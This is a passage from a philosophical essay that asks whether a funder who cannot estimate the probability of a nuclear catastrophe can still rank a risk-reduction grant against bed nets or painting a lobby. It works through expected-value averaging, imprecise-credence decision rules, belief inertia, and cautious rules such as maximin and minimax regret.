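| Her own reading of the arguments | 15% | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| The experts | 20% | 3% | 0.6% |
| The Fermi paradox | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| All four | 100% | | 1.18% |

She has the most confidence in the approach that implies the lowest risk, but nearly all of her 1.18% comes from the two that imply higher risks.

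Chappell also points out that no single objection is likely to defeat every approach. Suppose a paper convinces the funder that the Fermi paradox is no reason to expect a catastrophe. If she replaces that 10% with zero, her total drops to 0.68%. If she then loses all faith in the experts and replaces their 3% with zero as well, her total is still 0.081%, and the grant is worth about six lives, or 650 lobbies. Chappell can imagine lowering an estimate from 1% to 0.1%, but can't imagine what could show that there is nothing to worry about.

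The nets, by contrast, beat the grant at every stage of this example, and their break-even probability of 2.5% is in the middle of Chappell's range.

### Twenty orders of magnitude

It needn't matter much that a funder doesn't know the risk even to within a factor of a billion, though she might object that this stops her from filling in such a table.

Let *p* now stand for the figure that the best possible model of the risk would give. Suppose she thinks that *p* could be anywhere from 10⁻²⁰ to 1, and has the same confidence in each power of ten: as much that it lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁹ as that it lies between 10% and 100%. Her own probability is the average of *p*. For a quantity spread in this way between *a* and *b*, the average is

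(*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *a* at 10⁻²⁰ and *b* at 1, this is 1/46.05, or about 2.2%.

| How she spreads her confidence | Her probability | Lives the grant saves in expectation | Better than the lobby? | Better than the nets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over *p* itself, from 0 to 1 | 50% | 4,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Evenly over powers of ten, 10⁻²⁰ to 1 | 2.2% | 174 | Yes | No |
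| Evenly over powers of ten, 10⁻⁶⁶ to 1 | 0.66% | 53 | Yes | No |
| Evenly over powers of ten, 10⁻²⁰ to 10% | 0.23% | 18 | Yes | No |
| Evenly over powers of ten, 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 in 100 million | 0.00025 | No | No |

The average depends far more on the top of the range than on the bottom. When the range runs from 10⁻²⁰ to 1, the funder gives only 5% of her confidence to values above 10%, but they account for 90% of the average. Values below one in a million get 70% of her confidence and account for about a millionth of the average. So she thinks someone who knew the true *p* would probably choose the lobby, yet she values the grant 17,000 times as much as the lobby.

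If the funder lowers the bottom of the range to 10⁻⁶⁶, a figure that Alexander ridiculed in another context, the grant loses about two thirds of its value. If she changed only the bottom, she would have to lower it to about 10 to the power of minus 347,000 for the lobby to rank above the grant. If she instead leaves the bottom at 10⁻²⁰ and lowers the top, the lobby ranks above the grant once the top falls below about 1 in 22,000.

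A more general result doesn't depend on the even spread. If she has some confidence *c* that *p* is at least 1%, those cases add at least *c* × 1% to her average, whatever she thinks about the rest. (This is an instance of Markov's inequality.) For the average to stay below 1.25 in a million, *c* must be below one in 8,000. So a funder with a precise credence who ranks the lobby first must be more than 99.98% sure that the best model would put the risk under 1%, and hardly anyone who says "I have no idea" is that sure.

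### What the even spread assumes

These calculations are the strongest support for the reply, and they count against funding the lobby on the ground that the risk is probably tiny. But spreading probability evenly over powers of ten expresses a definite opinion about the risk, and a person who knows nothing has no obvious reason to hold it.

Norton discusses an old puzzle about a glass that contains wine and water, with at most twice as much of either as of the other. If you spread your confidence evenly over the ratio of water to wine, from 1/2 to 2, the chance that there is more wine than water is one third. If you spread it evenly over the ratio of wine to water, the chance is two thirds. The funder faces the same kind of choice. An even spread over *p* gives her 50%, an even spread over powers of ten gives her 2.2%, and her ignorance gives her no reason to prefer one over the other.

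For the glass, spreading confidence evenly over orders of magnitude is one way to treat the two descriptions alike, and it gives one half. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that ignorance about a length of time requires the same spread, because two people who know nothing should hold the same view whether they measure in minutes or seconds. Norton objects that these two people do know something, since they know that one number will be sixty times the other. In any case, the argument doesn't easily apply to the funder, because a probability has no units to change and can't go above 1.

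If the funder spreads her confidence about the wizard's story evenly from 10⁻²⁰ to 1, his story also gets a probability of 2.2%, and paying him $10 saves 174 million lives in expectation. She can avoid paying him by setting the upper limit of the range much lower for his story than for nuclear war. That is obviously right, but it relies on something she knows about wizards and wars.

### How often can she say 1%?

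Thorstad objects to the nontrivial probability gambit, in which a writer gives an ambitious claim a probability of about 1% without new evidence. His objection applies to the models too. He thinks strong claims about the far future should get a trivial probability by default, because most of them exclude one another. At most a hundred mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of 1%, and anyone can think of more than that.

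Much of this doesn't apply to the grant. Thorstad mainly targets a set of claims about a huge and safe future, and the case for the grant doesn't depend on any of them because it counts only the 8 billion people alive now. It depends only on the claim that the present risk isn't minuscule, and people do offer arguments for that, as David Mathers pointed out in the comments.

Thorstad also warns that the gambit gets worse with repetition, and this does apply to the funder. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone develop a new weapon, that someone decide to use it, and that every defence then fail. The funder has no idea how likely any of these steps is, so she gives the first a probability of 1%, and each of the others 1% given that the earlier steps have happened. The product is one in a million, which makes the grant worth 0.008 of a life, slightly less than the lobby. With no evidence,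 she could just as well have expressed "a modest chance" as 10% each time. The product would then have been one in a thousand, and the grant would have been worth 800 lobbies.

Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread the argument, which was about how expected value works. The point was that a model that deserves 99% confidence can't establish that the stakes are low if the remaining 1% goes to a model on which they are enormous. Chappell used the 1% as an illustration for readers who start from roughly similar probabilities, and wasn't trying to persuade anyone who thinks the true figure is negligible. This seems a fair defence of the original argument, but it also means that the argument was never addressed to the unbounded agnostic, who has no starting probabilities.

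Another commenter in the same discussion asked where the weights come from, and gave the example of asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2 (the right answer), 20 or 200. If 60% of them choose 2 and the rest divide equally between the other two, the average answer is about 45. Even a cautious child who gives each wrong answer only a tenth of an equal share (about 3%) gets an average of about 9. The commenter argued that people choose weights like 3% or 10% because those sound modest, but that a modest weight on an extreme model can outweigh all the others.

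The example is a little unfair, since nobody needs the average exponent, whereas the funder does need the average risk. But the worry about the weights is a good one, because her spread is only as well supported as her reasons for the weights. If she gives the gloomy models a decent share merely because they are on the list, she is applying the principle of indifference to models. With two gloomy models out of four, she could then raise their share from a half to two thirds by splitting each of them in two.

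### Poker without the rules

*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the blog The Violet Hour, argues that a probability means little until one has described the possibilities reasonably well. A poker player who knows the rules and the deck does well to calculate the chance that an opponent holds a particular hand. Someone who doesn't know the rules, what is in a deck, or even what a card game is could still assign probabilities to whatever possibilities came to mind and pick the best bet, but it would be much more sensible to ask what everyone is doing. The essay also suggests that people who seem to disagree about the probability of an AI disaster often disagree about how to describe the future.

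Alexander's strongest evidence on the other side is the record of good forecasters. Events to which the forecasting team Samotsvety gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who used its figures would do better than one who made up his own. He jokes that anyone who refuses to call these figures probabilities can call them "shmrobabilities" and use them in exactly the same way. The Violet Hour essay accepts such figures for near-term geopolitical questions, where forecasters have a record and the causes of past events are likely to recur. It argues that we have no comparable reason to trust forecasts of distant and novel events, at least until someone can explain why good forecasters are good and whether that explanation applies to such events.

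The funder can't keep asking about the rules forever, because she has to allocate the money. The essay quotes a defender of explicit numbers who argues, roughly, that we will make such decisions by some fuzzy version of expected value anyway, so we may as well write the probabilities down, where we can criticize them. The author replies that this works once everybody agrees that the game is poker.

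How much this matters depends on the catastrophe. "A nuclear war kills most of humanity" describes an event clearly enough, and people know a fair amount about what could lead to one. Even a partial description of the possibilities can be enough to set a lower bound on the risk. If the funder gives 10% of her confidence to the possibilities she can describe, and the risk on those is 1%, then the overall risk is at least 0.1%, whatever the risk is on the rest. But she has to supply the 10% and the 1%, and for a danger from a technology that doesn't exist yet, she may feel as unable to do that as the person who has never heard of cards.

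Filomeno makes a related distinction in *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities*. Indiana Jones stands before ten chests, knowing only that one of them contains treasure. Filomeno thinks that he should suspend judgement about each chest, and that nothing justifies giving each a probability of one tenth. He should still be more confident that the treasure is in one of chests 3 to 10 than that it is in chest 1 or 2, because there are more of them. But this comparison doesn't give a probability, and he can't make it if he doesn't know what the possibilities are. Even if the funder knew the possibilities, they couldn't use such a comparison to determine whether a catastrophe is more probable than 1.25 in a million.

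### Weights for no reason

The spread over models, the spread over powers of ten and the 10% for describable futures all depend on weights that the unbounded agnostic declines to assign. DiGiovanni finds precise credences more arbitrary than indeterminate ones in cases like this, and objects that settling on a single figure "seems to require favoring epistemic weights for no reason." Telling the agnostic to average her models assumes that she has weights for them, in which case she would have had a probability from the start.

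Elga would say that a perfectly rational funder must have an exact probability. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the grant should come before painting the lobby. Elga's thesis requires a precise credence but doesn't determine which one, and it is compatible with the same evidence permitting several. A funder who picked one in a billion would meet the requirement and then paint the lobby. To rule that out, one has to argue that one in a billion is too low given the evidence about nuclear war, and that argument has little to do with the nature of ignorance.

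Still, the reply is a good one to many people who say they don't know the probability. A funder who merely dislikes stating numbers has no good answer to it. Alexander points out that humans are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and anyone planning a mission would want to know that these are different. Chappell's slogan in *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*, that rough estimates are better than none, is sound advice for this funder. She could ask whether she is at least as confident that the best model would put the risk of nuclear war at 1% or more as she is that a fair coin will land heads twelve times in a row. If so, her probability is at least 2.4 in a million, and the grant is worth about two lobbies, even if she never writes the number down.

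Someone who holds that the evidence supports no probability will decline to answer the question about the coin. She isn't contradicting herself, and neither the principle of indifference nor the averages require her to answer. But her view is stronger than it first appears, because she has to maintain that everything people know about nuclear war, including the size of the arsenals and the near-misses, leaves open whether the risk is above or below one in a trillion. Few people would say that after a minute's thought. In the exchange with Thorstad, Chappell remarks that we can often know that a clearly positive estimate is better than zero without knowing the ideal estimate. A person who accepts this about nuclear war has started to set a lower bound on its probability, even if she doesn't choose a single number.

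## Does a range of probabilities let the funder rank the options?

A person who declines to pick a single probability for nuclear war can still say how low and how high it might reasonably be. Many philosophers think thin evidence calls for such a range, and that a single figure would be a mistake even for someone with unlimited time and brainpower. Elga rejects this view, but his examples of questions that make it tempting include whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century.

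The case for ranges often starts from examples like the coin of unknown bias. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses an urn of a hundred marbles whose colours you know nothing about. The principle of indifference gives black a probability of one half if the options are black and not black, but one eleventh if they are the eleven basic colour words of English. The philosopher James Joyce thinks that anyone who gives a single figure for such an urn, however they list the colours, is acting as if they had evidence that they don't have.

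Isaac Levi, an early defender of ranges, argued that refusing to give a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary, rather than from muddle or laziness (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Peter Walley, who wrote an influential book on the subject, thought that even clever reasoning cannot find the most probable hypothesis when there is little information.

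Ranges can also stop a person from getting a forecast out of nothing. Richard Gott's version of the Doomsday argument estimates how many humans there will ever be from how many there have been so far. Treat your own place in the order of births as random, and start out thinking that the total is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. Then there is a 95% chance that the total will be less than twenty times the number of births to date. If there have been 100 billion births, that means fewer than 2 trillion people ever. Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, objects that nobody should be able to learn this from ignorance, and proposes starting with a whole set of probability distributions, which together predict nothing. (The particular distributions in the paper don't manage this, since all of them put the 95% limit below twenty times the births so far. A set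 with flatter ones does. If you spread your confidence evenly over all totals up to some maximum, you can make the limit as high as you like by raising the maximum.)

### Better on every figure in the range

For a funder with a range, the grant has a different expected value at each probability in it, so she needs a rule that turns all of these into a ranking. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the main candidates. Let *P* be her set of probabilities, and let *V*ₚ(*a*) be the expected value of option *a* when the probability of catastrophe is *p*. Under maximality,

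*a* is better than *b* if and only if *V*ₚ(*a*) > *V*ₚ(*b*) for every *p* in *P*,

and an option is permitted if no available option is better than it. A rival rule, E-admissibility, skips the ranking and goes straight to what is permitted:

*a* is permitted if and only if, for at least one *p* in *P*, *V*ₚ(*a*) ≥ *V*ₚ(*b*) for every available option *b*.

This rule permits an option if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one probability in the set. Troffaes applies both rules only after removing any option that another dominates, so neither rule permits burning the money.

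Suppose the funder's range runs from one in 100,000 to 10%. The grant saves 8,000*p* lives in expectation, so it is worth between 0.08 and 800 lives. The lobby is worth 0.01 lives, so the grant is better at every probability in the range. The nets are worth 200 lives, which is more than the grant only if the probability is below 2.5%, so the two are incomparable and the funder may choose either.

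If she has a vacuous credence instead, the grant's value ranges from zero to 8,000 lives. This makes the grant incomparable with both the nets and the lobby, so the unbounded agnostic choosing between the grant and the lobby may fund either one.

| Her range for the catastrophe | Lives the grant saves in expectation | Compared with the lobby (0.01) | Compared with the nets (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
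| 3% to 10% | 240 to 800 | Better | Better |
| 1 in 100,000 to 10% | 0.08 to 800 | Better | Incomparable |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1% | 0.08 to 80 | Better | Worse |
| 1 in 10 million to 10% | 0.0008 to 800 | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 8,000 | Incomparable | Incomparable |

So a funder with a modest lower bound can decline to name a probability, allow a range whose top is 10,000 times its bottom, and still say that painting the lobby would be a mistake. This answers people who think she must either produce a number or stop talking about priorities. But it doesn't help a funder who has no lower bound. With her range, the grant isn't better than painting the lobby, so anyone who defends her by appealing to ranges has accepted the four-line argument.

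Comparing options at one probability at a time can let the funder rank them even when their ranges of value overlap. The second grant from earlier costs the same as the first and removes twice as much of the risk. If the probability is anywhere from one in 100,000 to 10%, the second grant is worth between 0.16 and 1,600 lives, and the first between 0.08 and 800. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the second grant is still better because it saves twice as many lives whatever the risk is. Some people use a cruder rule, interval dominance, which ranks one option above another only if its worst figure is above the other's best, and so doesn't rank either grant above the other.

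With two options, maximality and E-admissibility always permit the same choices, but with three they can differ. Suppose the funder could also split her million equally between the grant and the nets, and that the extra administration would reduce the expected number of lives saved by one. Splitting is then worth 4,000*p* + 99 lives. The nets beat splitting whenever the risk is below 2.525%, and the grant beats it whenever the risk is above 2.475%, so splitting is never the best option and E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality permits it, because neither the nets nor the grant beats it across the whole range. Troffaes has a similar case with bets on a coin, in which maximality permits taking a sure payment even though, for each possible chance of heads, some other bet is better. People who like to hedge may prefer maximality because it permits such choices.

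Adding the nets also changes whether the agnostic may paint the lobby. The nets are better than painting the lobby at every probability, so both rules forbid painting it when all three options are available. But they forbid it because of the nets, and she has still learned nothing about how the grant compares with painting the lobby.

### How much is incomparable

A funder whose range is one in 100,000 to 10% can't rank the grant against any rival worth between 0.08 and 800 lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia's test for telling incomparable options from equal ones is to improve one slightly and see whether it becomes the better option. If nets became so cheap that $1 million saved 400 children instead of 200, she still couldn't rank them against the grant, so the two are incomparable rather than equal.

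For the unbounded agnostic, the gap ranges from zero to 8,000 lives, so she can't object even to a colleague who makes the grant instead of saving 7,999 children for certain. Someone might adopt agnosticism because it permits her to work on catastrophes, but it permits many other choices too.

### Evidence that changes nothing

The agnostic might hope that her condition is temporary and that she will get a lower bound once more evidence arrives. On the usual account of learning with imprecise credences, she won't. That account tells her to update each probability in her set separately. Suppose she learns something that is 1,000 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, perhaps that several nuclear powers have ordered their citizens into shelters. A starting probability of *p* then becomes

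1,000*p* / (1 + 999*p*).

| Starting probability | After evidence of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a thousand trillion | about 1 in a trillion |
| 1.25 in a billion | about 1.25 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99% |
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 1 | 1 |

After the sirens, the funder whose range ran from one in 100,000 to 10% has a range of about 1% to 99%. The grant was worth at least 0.08 lives to her and is now worth at least 79. The evidence would have had to be about 2,600 to 1 for that minimum to exceed the value of the nets. But the agnostic's range is still 0 to 1, because for any probability *q* in that range, her set included a starting probability that the sirens raise to *q*, which is *q* / (1,000 − 999*q*).

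Philosophers call this belief inertia, and no amount of evidence removes it. Rinard describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only a tenth of them are. Someone whose credence in each hypothesis ranges from 0 to 1 draws a marble and puts it back four billion times, getting green every time. Each draw is ten-to-one evidence that all the marbles are green, yet the range for that hypothesis is still 0 to 1. Rinard thinks, surely rightly, that this person should at least find it more probable than not. Excluding 0 and 1 themselves makes no difference, because after updating, the remaining probabilities still cover everything between them.

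Walley knew about the problem but wasn't troubled by it. He regarded vacuous credences as trivial models of a trivial state of mind and said that nobody should expect them to be useful in practice, but that ranges close to vacuous can lead to sensible conclusions. Joyce accepts inertia too. He argues that if you know nothing about a coin's bias, you also know nothing about how a run of heads should change your opinion of the next toss. This is harder to accept for the shelters, because the agnostic knows which way the evidence points and how strongly.

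Another response is to change the rule for learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions proposals to discard the starting probabilities that made the evidence extremely unlikely. Suppose the agnostic discards every starting probability that made the evidence less than a hundredth as likely as the most favourable one did. This removes everything below about 0.9%, and updating moves the rest to between 90% and 100%, so she goes from no idea to near certainty in one step. If she also had a vacuous credence in the wizard's powers, he could make her nearly certain of them in the same way, by correctly naming a number she had picked between 1 and 1,000.

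In *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, Xu (2025) finds that inertia can also make a person's beliefs depend on whether she became aware of a possibility before or after she got her evidence, and considers this difficult to accept. Two funders who have thought of the same dangers and read the same reports could therefore disagree only because they did these things in a different order.

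### Can a reasonable person exclude nothing?

Inertia is a good reason not to hold a vacuous credence about anything you hope to learn about. Rinard also has an argument that doesn't depend on learning. Suppose one urn contains only green marbles and a mystery urn contains marbles of unknown colours. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn. On the usual reading of imprecise credences, this means that every probability function in your set must make green more likely from the first urn, so none can give green from the mystery urn a probability of 1. You should also be more confident of drawing green from an urn of a million marbles, all green except one, than from the mystery urn. Your range for the mystery urn must therefore stay below 999,999 in a million, so a range of 0 to 1 is wrong however little you know about that urn.

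The same reasoning applies to the bottom of the range. Rinard suggests that the interval from 0.00001 to 0.99999 can accurately describe a reasonable person's attitude to the mystery urn. The lower figure is one in 100,000, the probability at which the grant is worth eight lobbies. If complete ignorance about nuclear war required the same attitude, the funder would get her lower bound from ignorance alone.

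A range of probabilities probably doesn't let the funder rank the options. If you know little about an urn, you shouldn't be nearly certain that a marble drawn from it isn't green, because green is an ordinary colour for a marble. But you could be nearly certain that the marble doesn't have a portrait of Keynes painted on it, even though you know just as little about the urn. The funder has to claim that nuclear war is more like the green marble than the portrait. Most people would agree, but they would be relying on what they know about war.

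Rinard's discussion of what draws people to vacuous credences is more helpful to the funder. One motive is the thought that she mustn't rule out a probability of one in a trillion because it might be the true chance. But she can exclude it as her credence without being certain that the true chance is higher, because a credence is different from a guess at the true chance. In an example of Joyce's, a fair coin toss decides whether you are given an urn of only blue balls or one of only red balls. The chance of drawing blue is either 0 or 1, and you don't know which, but your credence in blue should be exactly one half. Many people who say they can't set a lower bound may have overlooked this distinction because they think a lower bound would require proof that the danger is real.

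Rinard acknowledges that the argument assumes a person with an imprecise credence is definitely more confident of one thing than another only when every function in the set agrees. A defender of vacuous credences could look for a different interpretation. Others have defended imprecise credences in general against inertia. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of them. Moss argues that imprecise credences can support many more kinds of rational requirement than precise ones can, including requirements on the set as a whole. These replies may well succeed for imprecise credences in general, but it is much less clear that they work for the range from 0 to 1, which is the one the agnostic needs.

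### Where the ends of a range come from

If the funder's range can't include every probability, she needs a rule for where it stops. The simplest rule is to include every probability compatible with her evidence and no others. Vallinder argues that this rule leads to widespread inertia. A person with no evidence can rule out almost nothing, so she starts with a maximally wide range on every question that logic alone doesn't settle, and most of those ranges then stay the same as she gets evidence. To avoid this, she has to exclude some probabilities for reasons other than evidence, but the main attraction of a range over a single number was that it didn't go beyond the evidence.

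Cutting off the ends of the range isn't always enough to restore learning either. Suppose you don't know a coin's bias, and your set of starting estimates for the probability of heads all lie between 10% and 90%. You then see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. One estimate in the set starts at 19% and is held as firmly as if it were based on 30,000 earlier tosses, so it moves only to 20%. Vallinder proves that for any figure inside the original range, some estimate is held firmly enough to end up there, so the range never narrows. If you leave out every estimate held more firmly than 100 earlier tosses would justify, the range shrinks to between 46% and 54%. That looks right, but the limit of 100 didn't come from the evidence. The funder has the same difficulty with the decades without a nuclear war, because people disagree about how much those decades should count.

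We seem able to rule out some probabilities without a theory of how we do it. Vallinder's friend Jakob loves spicy food and sometimes orders phaal, an extremely hot curry. A probability of 0.001 that he will have it tonight is too low, and 0.9 is too high, though nobody has calculated the chances. Most people's lower bounds for the chance of nuclear war probably come from similar judgements.

If single probabilities are objectionable because the evidence doesn't favour 0.1 over 0.10001, the exact ends of an interval are objectionable for the same reason. Rinard compares finding them to looking for the first shade on a colour chart that isn't definitely red. Some numbers are clearly too low to be your credence, but there is no exact point at which they stop being clearly too low. Rinard therefore suggests using an interval only to rule out the numbers outside it, without saying anything about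 those inside. Several intervals can then accurately describe the same person's credence, some more specifically than others. *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* extends this to the general claim that no description of a person's beliefs can be both completely accurate and as specific as possible.

A funder could also adopt someone else's range of probabilities. *Deference principles for imprecise credences* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2025) asks how to defer to someone whose credences are imprecise, and justifies deferring when you think that person's beliefs lead to better decisions than yours do. If the funder thinks this of a specialist on nuclear strategy, she may have good reason to adopt the specialist's lower bound, but the specialist still needs a basis for it.

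This vagueness doesn't affect the comparison with the lobby. Even if the funder can't say whether her range starts at one in 100,000 or one in 50,000, the grant is better than the paint in both cases. The exact lower end matters only when it is near a break-even probability. It would matter, for example, to someone comparing the grant with the nets who can't decide whether her range starts at 2% or 3%.

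### Two bets on the rain

Elga's argument for precise credences concerns what people with ranges do when they face one choice after another. Let *H* be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. You care only about money, and you know that I am about to offer you two bets in quick succession:

| | If it rains | If it doesn't | Sharp probabilities that favour accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | You lose $10 | You win $15 | Below 60% |
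| Bet B | You win $15 | You lose $10 | Above 40% |

If you take both bets, you gain $5 whatever the weather. Someone who is confident of rain expects to do better with Bet B alone, but refusing both is foolish because it leaves you $5 worse off than accepting both. A person with a precise credence never refuses both, because every probability is below 60% or above 40%, so at least one of the bets looks good.

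Now suppose your credence in rain is the range from 10% to 80%. Bet A has an expected value of $12.50 at 10% and minus $5 at 80%. Bet B has an expected value of minus $7.50 at 10% and $10 at 80%. Under maximality, accepting each bet is incomparable with refusing it, so you may refuse Bet A and then Bet B. Elga concludes that the rule permits something no perfectly rational person would do.

A funder can lose more than $5 this way. Suppose the unbounded agnostic has set aside her million for nets. Someone offers to swap the nets for the grant, and she may accept because the two are incomparable. Someone else then offers to swap the grant for a painted lobby, and she may accept that too. Maximality permits both swaps, but she has given up 200 lives for a hundredth of one. If her range started at one in 100,000, she couldn't end up with the lobby, but two swaps could still take her from the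 nets to a project worth a tenth of a life.

Elga considers several repairs. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, which for rain is 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to you. But if the evidence is too thin to justify a precise credence of 45%, it is hard to see how it could justify a precise price. Another is to let your choices narrow your range, so that refusing Bet A leaves you with a range from 60% to 80% and makes Bet B attractive. But then putting on a rain poncho would make you confident of rain, though your clothes are not evidence about the weather. A third is to form a plan when you refuse Bet A and stick to it. Elga answers that Bet B's payoffs are the same whether or not you were offered Bet A, so if you care only about money, your earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

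Philosophers have answered Elga in three main ways. One reply comes from Bradley and Steele (2014), who argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that he assumes too much about rationality, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they think a legitimate decision rule may permit refusing both bets. They also point out that a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, because someone who can't rank two goods could in principle be led through a series of bad swaps. That conclusion seems too strong, since plenty of people can't rank a career in music against one in medicine.

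Others have looked for a rule that forbids refusing both bets. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that there is one. Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected value escapes the original argument, though this rule has odd results elsewhere, such as sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information.

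Moss looks to psychology instead of decision rules, and holds that a person with an imprecise credence has to identify with a precise one when she acts. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, takes this to mean accepting a claim about the probabilities for the purpose of the decision, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence. If the unbounded agnostic identifies with 1% and sticks to it, no one can lead her from choosing the nets to choosing the lobby. But if one in a billion is also in her set, she could identify with that and choose the lobby. She would be consistent but would still have no reason to think the grant was better.

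### One probability is enough for a veto

Gregory Lewis's *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* raises a different worry, that decision rules for imprecise credences make people far too sceptical. It calls these rules "radically anti-majoritarian" because a single probability in the set can veto a comparison that all the others support. In the table above, for example, when the range runs from one in ten million to 10%, the grant is incomparable with the lobby because of the probabilities below 1.25 in a million. If the funder had instead given equal weight to each factor of ten in that range, her probability would have been about 0.7%, and the grant would have been worth 58 lives.

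Lewis grants that the veto would be reasonable if people had no idea which probabilities in the set were more plausible, but he thinks they nearly always have some idea. Someone may think the probability of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70% and still find one of these more sensible. Lewis would rather turn such impressions into a rough distribution, and then revise it, than throw them away. He also points out that people can't see clearly which set of probabilities is theirs. Two sets may seem to describe the funder's uncertainty equally well, but if the lowest probability is one in 100,000 in the first and one in ten million in the second, the grant beats the lobby only on the first.

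Lewis's evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017 a forecasting site asked whether any EU country besides the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries and put the probability at 10%. No country did, so he scored 0.02 on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering 50% earns 0.5. The typical forecaster did slightly better on that question. Across all the questions he answered, Lewis averaged about 0.23 and the typical forecaster about 0.32, so quick guesses by people who know little still beat chance comfortably. Someone whose range of probabilities included figures above 50% couldn't have said that betting against a referendum at even odds was better than not betting.

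Lewis recognizes that forecasters can draw on a track record for referendums but not for the end of civilization. He replies that they often have to go beyond the track record on ordinary questions too. In 2019 they had to judge whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as Donald Trump's chief of staff, and they had no statistic for how much to adjust their estimates when anonymous sources said that he was on shaky ground. This makes the two kinds of question more alike, but they still differ because a forecaster who misjudges such rumours finds out within a year and has many more chances to improve.

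DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, defends the sort of indeterminacy that Lewis finds excessive. DiGiovanni argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live, should suspend judgement about which strategy is better. They haven't thought of many of the futures that matter to their decision, and their hunches about which act is better can't account for those futures precisely enough to be trusted. Some plausible ways of filling in the numbers make one act better, others make it worse, and choosing between them would be arbitrary. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, adds that people shouldn't always force a comparison by asking for their best guess, even if they never write down an expected value.

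Anyone persuaded by Elga will reject this because it relies on imprecise credences. For everyone else, the disagreement with Lewis is about whether the impressions that make 5% seem more sensible than 70% are evidence or just habits of mind. They may be evidence on some questions but not others. It is easy to believe that nobody's hunches track the effects of a donation on the next million years. The grant's value in the example depends on much less, because only the 8 billion people alive now count and the only unknown is *p*. Someone could accept all of DiGiovanni's claims about the far future and still have a lower bound on the risk of a nuclear war in their own lifetime.

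*A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that a person can have reason to prefer an act even when its expected value isn't higher on every probability, especially when practical considerations are included. A funder who can't rank the grant and the nets will want such a reason, because maximality permits her to give her million dollars to either but doesn't favor one over the other.

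## Can a cautious decision rule supply the ranking?

Maximality leaves the unbounded agnostic free to paint the lobby, because it ranks one option above another only when the first does better under every probability in her set. Other rules produce a complete ranking from the same set, even if it runs from 0 to 1. Under the best known of them, she should guard against the worst case, which is what many people feel they should do when the stakes are enormous and nobody knows the odds. The four-line argument was about expected value, so it doesn't rule out these rules.

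### Counting the dead

Under maximin expected value, the funder calculates each option's expected value at every probability in her set and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the rule its standard foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They connect it with the statistician Abraham Wald, who thought in 1950 that a worst-case rule was generally reasonable for an experimenter who doesn't know the starting probabilities.

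Suppose the funder wants as few people as possible to die, and converts any other benefit of an option into an equivalent number of deaths avoided. With a vacuous credence, only the two ends of the probability range matter.

| Option | Net expected deaths if the probability is 0 | Net expected deaths if the probability is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the lobby | −0.01 | 7,999,999,999.99 |
| Buy the nets | −200 | 7,999,999,800 |
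| Make the grant | 0 | 7,999,992,000 |

Every option does worst when the probability is 1, and there the grant does best. So maximin expected value puts the grant ahead of both the lobby and the nets, and ahead of any other rival worth less than 8,000 lives. (The table is generous to the nets, since the 200 children might well die in the catastrophe too.)

Maximin expected value judges each option by its expected value under the worst probability, not by its worst possible outcome. If a funder compared worst outcomes, painting the lobby would beat making the grant, because everyone dies in both cases but the painted lobby gives people some enjoyment first. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, points out that caution this extreme favours a small sure benefit over protection against disaster: "If we might die in a nuclear war, at least we'll all be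 healthier!" Maximin expected value avoids this because, even if the catastrophe is otherwise certain, the grant provides a one-in-a-million chance that 8 billion people survive, which counts as 8,000 lives.

### Regret, and a dial for pessimism

Another cautious rule, minimax regret, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. An option's regret at a given probability is how far it falls short of the best option at that probability. The rule is to choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

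If the rival is worth *t* lives, the funder regrets the grant most when the probability is 0, because she has given up *t* lives for nothing. She regrets the rival most when the probability is 1, because she could have saved 8,000 lives and saved only *t*. So she should make the grant when

*t* < 8,000 − *t*,

or in other words when 8,000 is more than twice the rival's value. Against the lobby her greatest regrets are 0.01 and 7,999.99 lives, and against the nets they are 200 and 7,800. The grant wins both times, and would go on winning until the rival was worth 4,000 lives.

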